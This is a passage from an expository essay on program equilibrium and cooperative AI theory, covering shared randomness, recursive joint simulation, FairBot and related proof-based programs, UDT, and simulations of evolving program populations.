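If all the programs share one random sequence, they can sustain any average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others can hold them to. With separate sequences, they can't always. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one chain of simulations. Each of the others notices the defection with probability 3/4, but in separate simulations, so both hire a lawyer only 9 times in 16. The first pirate averages 10.75, more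 than the 10 he would get by cooperating. The other pirates could punish him by defecting instead, but he would still average more than 10.

Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows, and it is still an open question which equilibria they can sustain. This restriction disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action.

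### Watching a simulation together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a device simulates the two agents playing the game and shows both of them the simulation. One simulation isn't enough for cooperation. If the simulated agents see no simulation themselves, agents who do see one know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do, so they defect.

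In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. At every level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device won't start another simulation and the agents must act at once. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs. An agent that has just watched 30 nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or inside the 31st.

Suppose both agents follow grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until it sees a defection and defects from then on. An agent considering defection has a 1% chance of being real, in which case defecting earns it 5 instead of 3. Otherwise, the agents above it see the defection and also defect, and the real payoff falls from 3 to 1. On average, defecting lowers the payoff by 1.96. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with the innermost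 simulation as the first round. They also show that this still holds when an agent reasons from inside the game, unsure of its own level. A UDT agent doesn't need that second result to choose its policy, because the policy covers all its instances, simulated or real.

Because of the equivalence, the bad equilibria of repeated games also exist here. Kovarik and colleagues describe one in which one agent must cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of simulations they have seen is divisible by 10. With a 1% chance of refusal, this happens about one time in ten, so the first agent's average payoff is about 2.7 and the other's is about 3.2.

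### Cooperative programs and updateless agents

These programs all cooperate because somebody wrote them to cooperate under certain conditions. None of the results derives FairBot from UDT. In the theory of program equilibrium, the rational players are the people who submit the programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) observe in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that program equilibrium "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason".

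UDT can explain why an agent should cooperate with FairBot. If FairBot can prove whatever the agent will do, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, so this is a single-agent problem and the agent should cooperate. But FairBot itself never compares the payoffs of cooperating and defecting, which is why it cooperates with CooperateBot, while a UDT agent would defect and earn 5.

Critch and colleagues describe a program that comes somewhat closer to UDT. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. It cooperates with another program of the same kind and with a bounded FairBot. Like the proof-searching UDT agent, it takes account of what follows from its own action, but it doesn't check what would follow if it defected.

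Suppose instead that two UDT agents each choose a program to submit. Each must then form expectations about the other's program, so the interactive problem returns. Say an agent expects to meet FairBot with probability *f*, CooperateBot with probability *c*, and otherwise DefectBot. If it must choose between FairBot and DefectBot, it should submit FairBot only if *f* is greater than *c*. PrudentBot would do at least as well as either against these three opponents, but no program does best against every opponent. For example, if two versions of CliqueBot differ only by a comment, the only program that gets 3 against each version is that version itself, so no program gets 3 against both.

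Slepnev made a similar complaint before LaVictoire and his co-authors published their paper. Many people were excited about the work, but he kept saying that it would lead to a "zoo of solutions" rather than a way forward. Years later, he thought he had been right. His criticism deserves some weight because he had proved the central result about FairBot himself.

Reading each other's code doesn't resolve Chicken either. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomise remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs. One driver can submit "always straight" and the other "always swerve", and neither gains by submitting a different program. The drivers still have no way to decide who submits which program.

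Demski argues instead that FairBot's success involves a hidden form of repeated play. One can work out what proof-based programs do by imagining a series of rounds in which a statement counts as provable if it was true in every earlier round. FairBot then plays grim trigger, cooperating from the first round until the opponent defects. One can use the same method to work out what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD.

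| Round | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 3 and later | Defects | Cooperates |

Round 1 has no earlier rounds, so every statement counts as provable, including that CUPOD will cooperate and that FairBot will defect. Both statements are false in that round, so neither counts as provable afterwards, and each program switches to the action it takes when it finds no proof. The programs settle on the outcome that Duclaux and colleagues proved for bounded searches.

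Demski offers this reading as an intuition, not a proof. He takes it as support for his view that agents have to learn before they can coordinate. On this view, FairBot avoids the bad equilibria of repeated play because its programmers chose a good strategy for it. UDT doesn't prescribe that strategy for two agents.

Even so, FairBot can cooperate with programs that nobody designed to match it, which CliqueBot cannot do. FairBot checks its opponent, so it loses nothing if the opponent defects, whereas Hofstadter had to assume that his friends would all reason alike, and most of them defected. Having many cooperative programs is also less of a problem if they cooperate with one another, as FairBot and PrudentBot do.

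Some evidence suggests such programs could spread. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including a bounded FairBot, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every random starting population they tried ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. They had to assume an answer to the open question about proof lengths, which affects a few of the match results. Under the opposite answer, about 96% of the populations end in full cooperation. The bounded FairBot was also part of every fully cooperative equilibrium among the eight programs. The result depends on which programs are in the population. The simulation also selects programs by their past success, whereas an updateless agent has to choose its policy before seeing any results.
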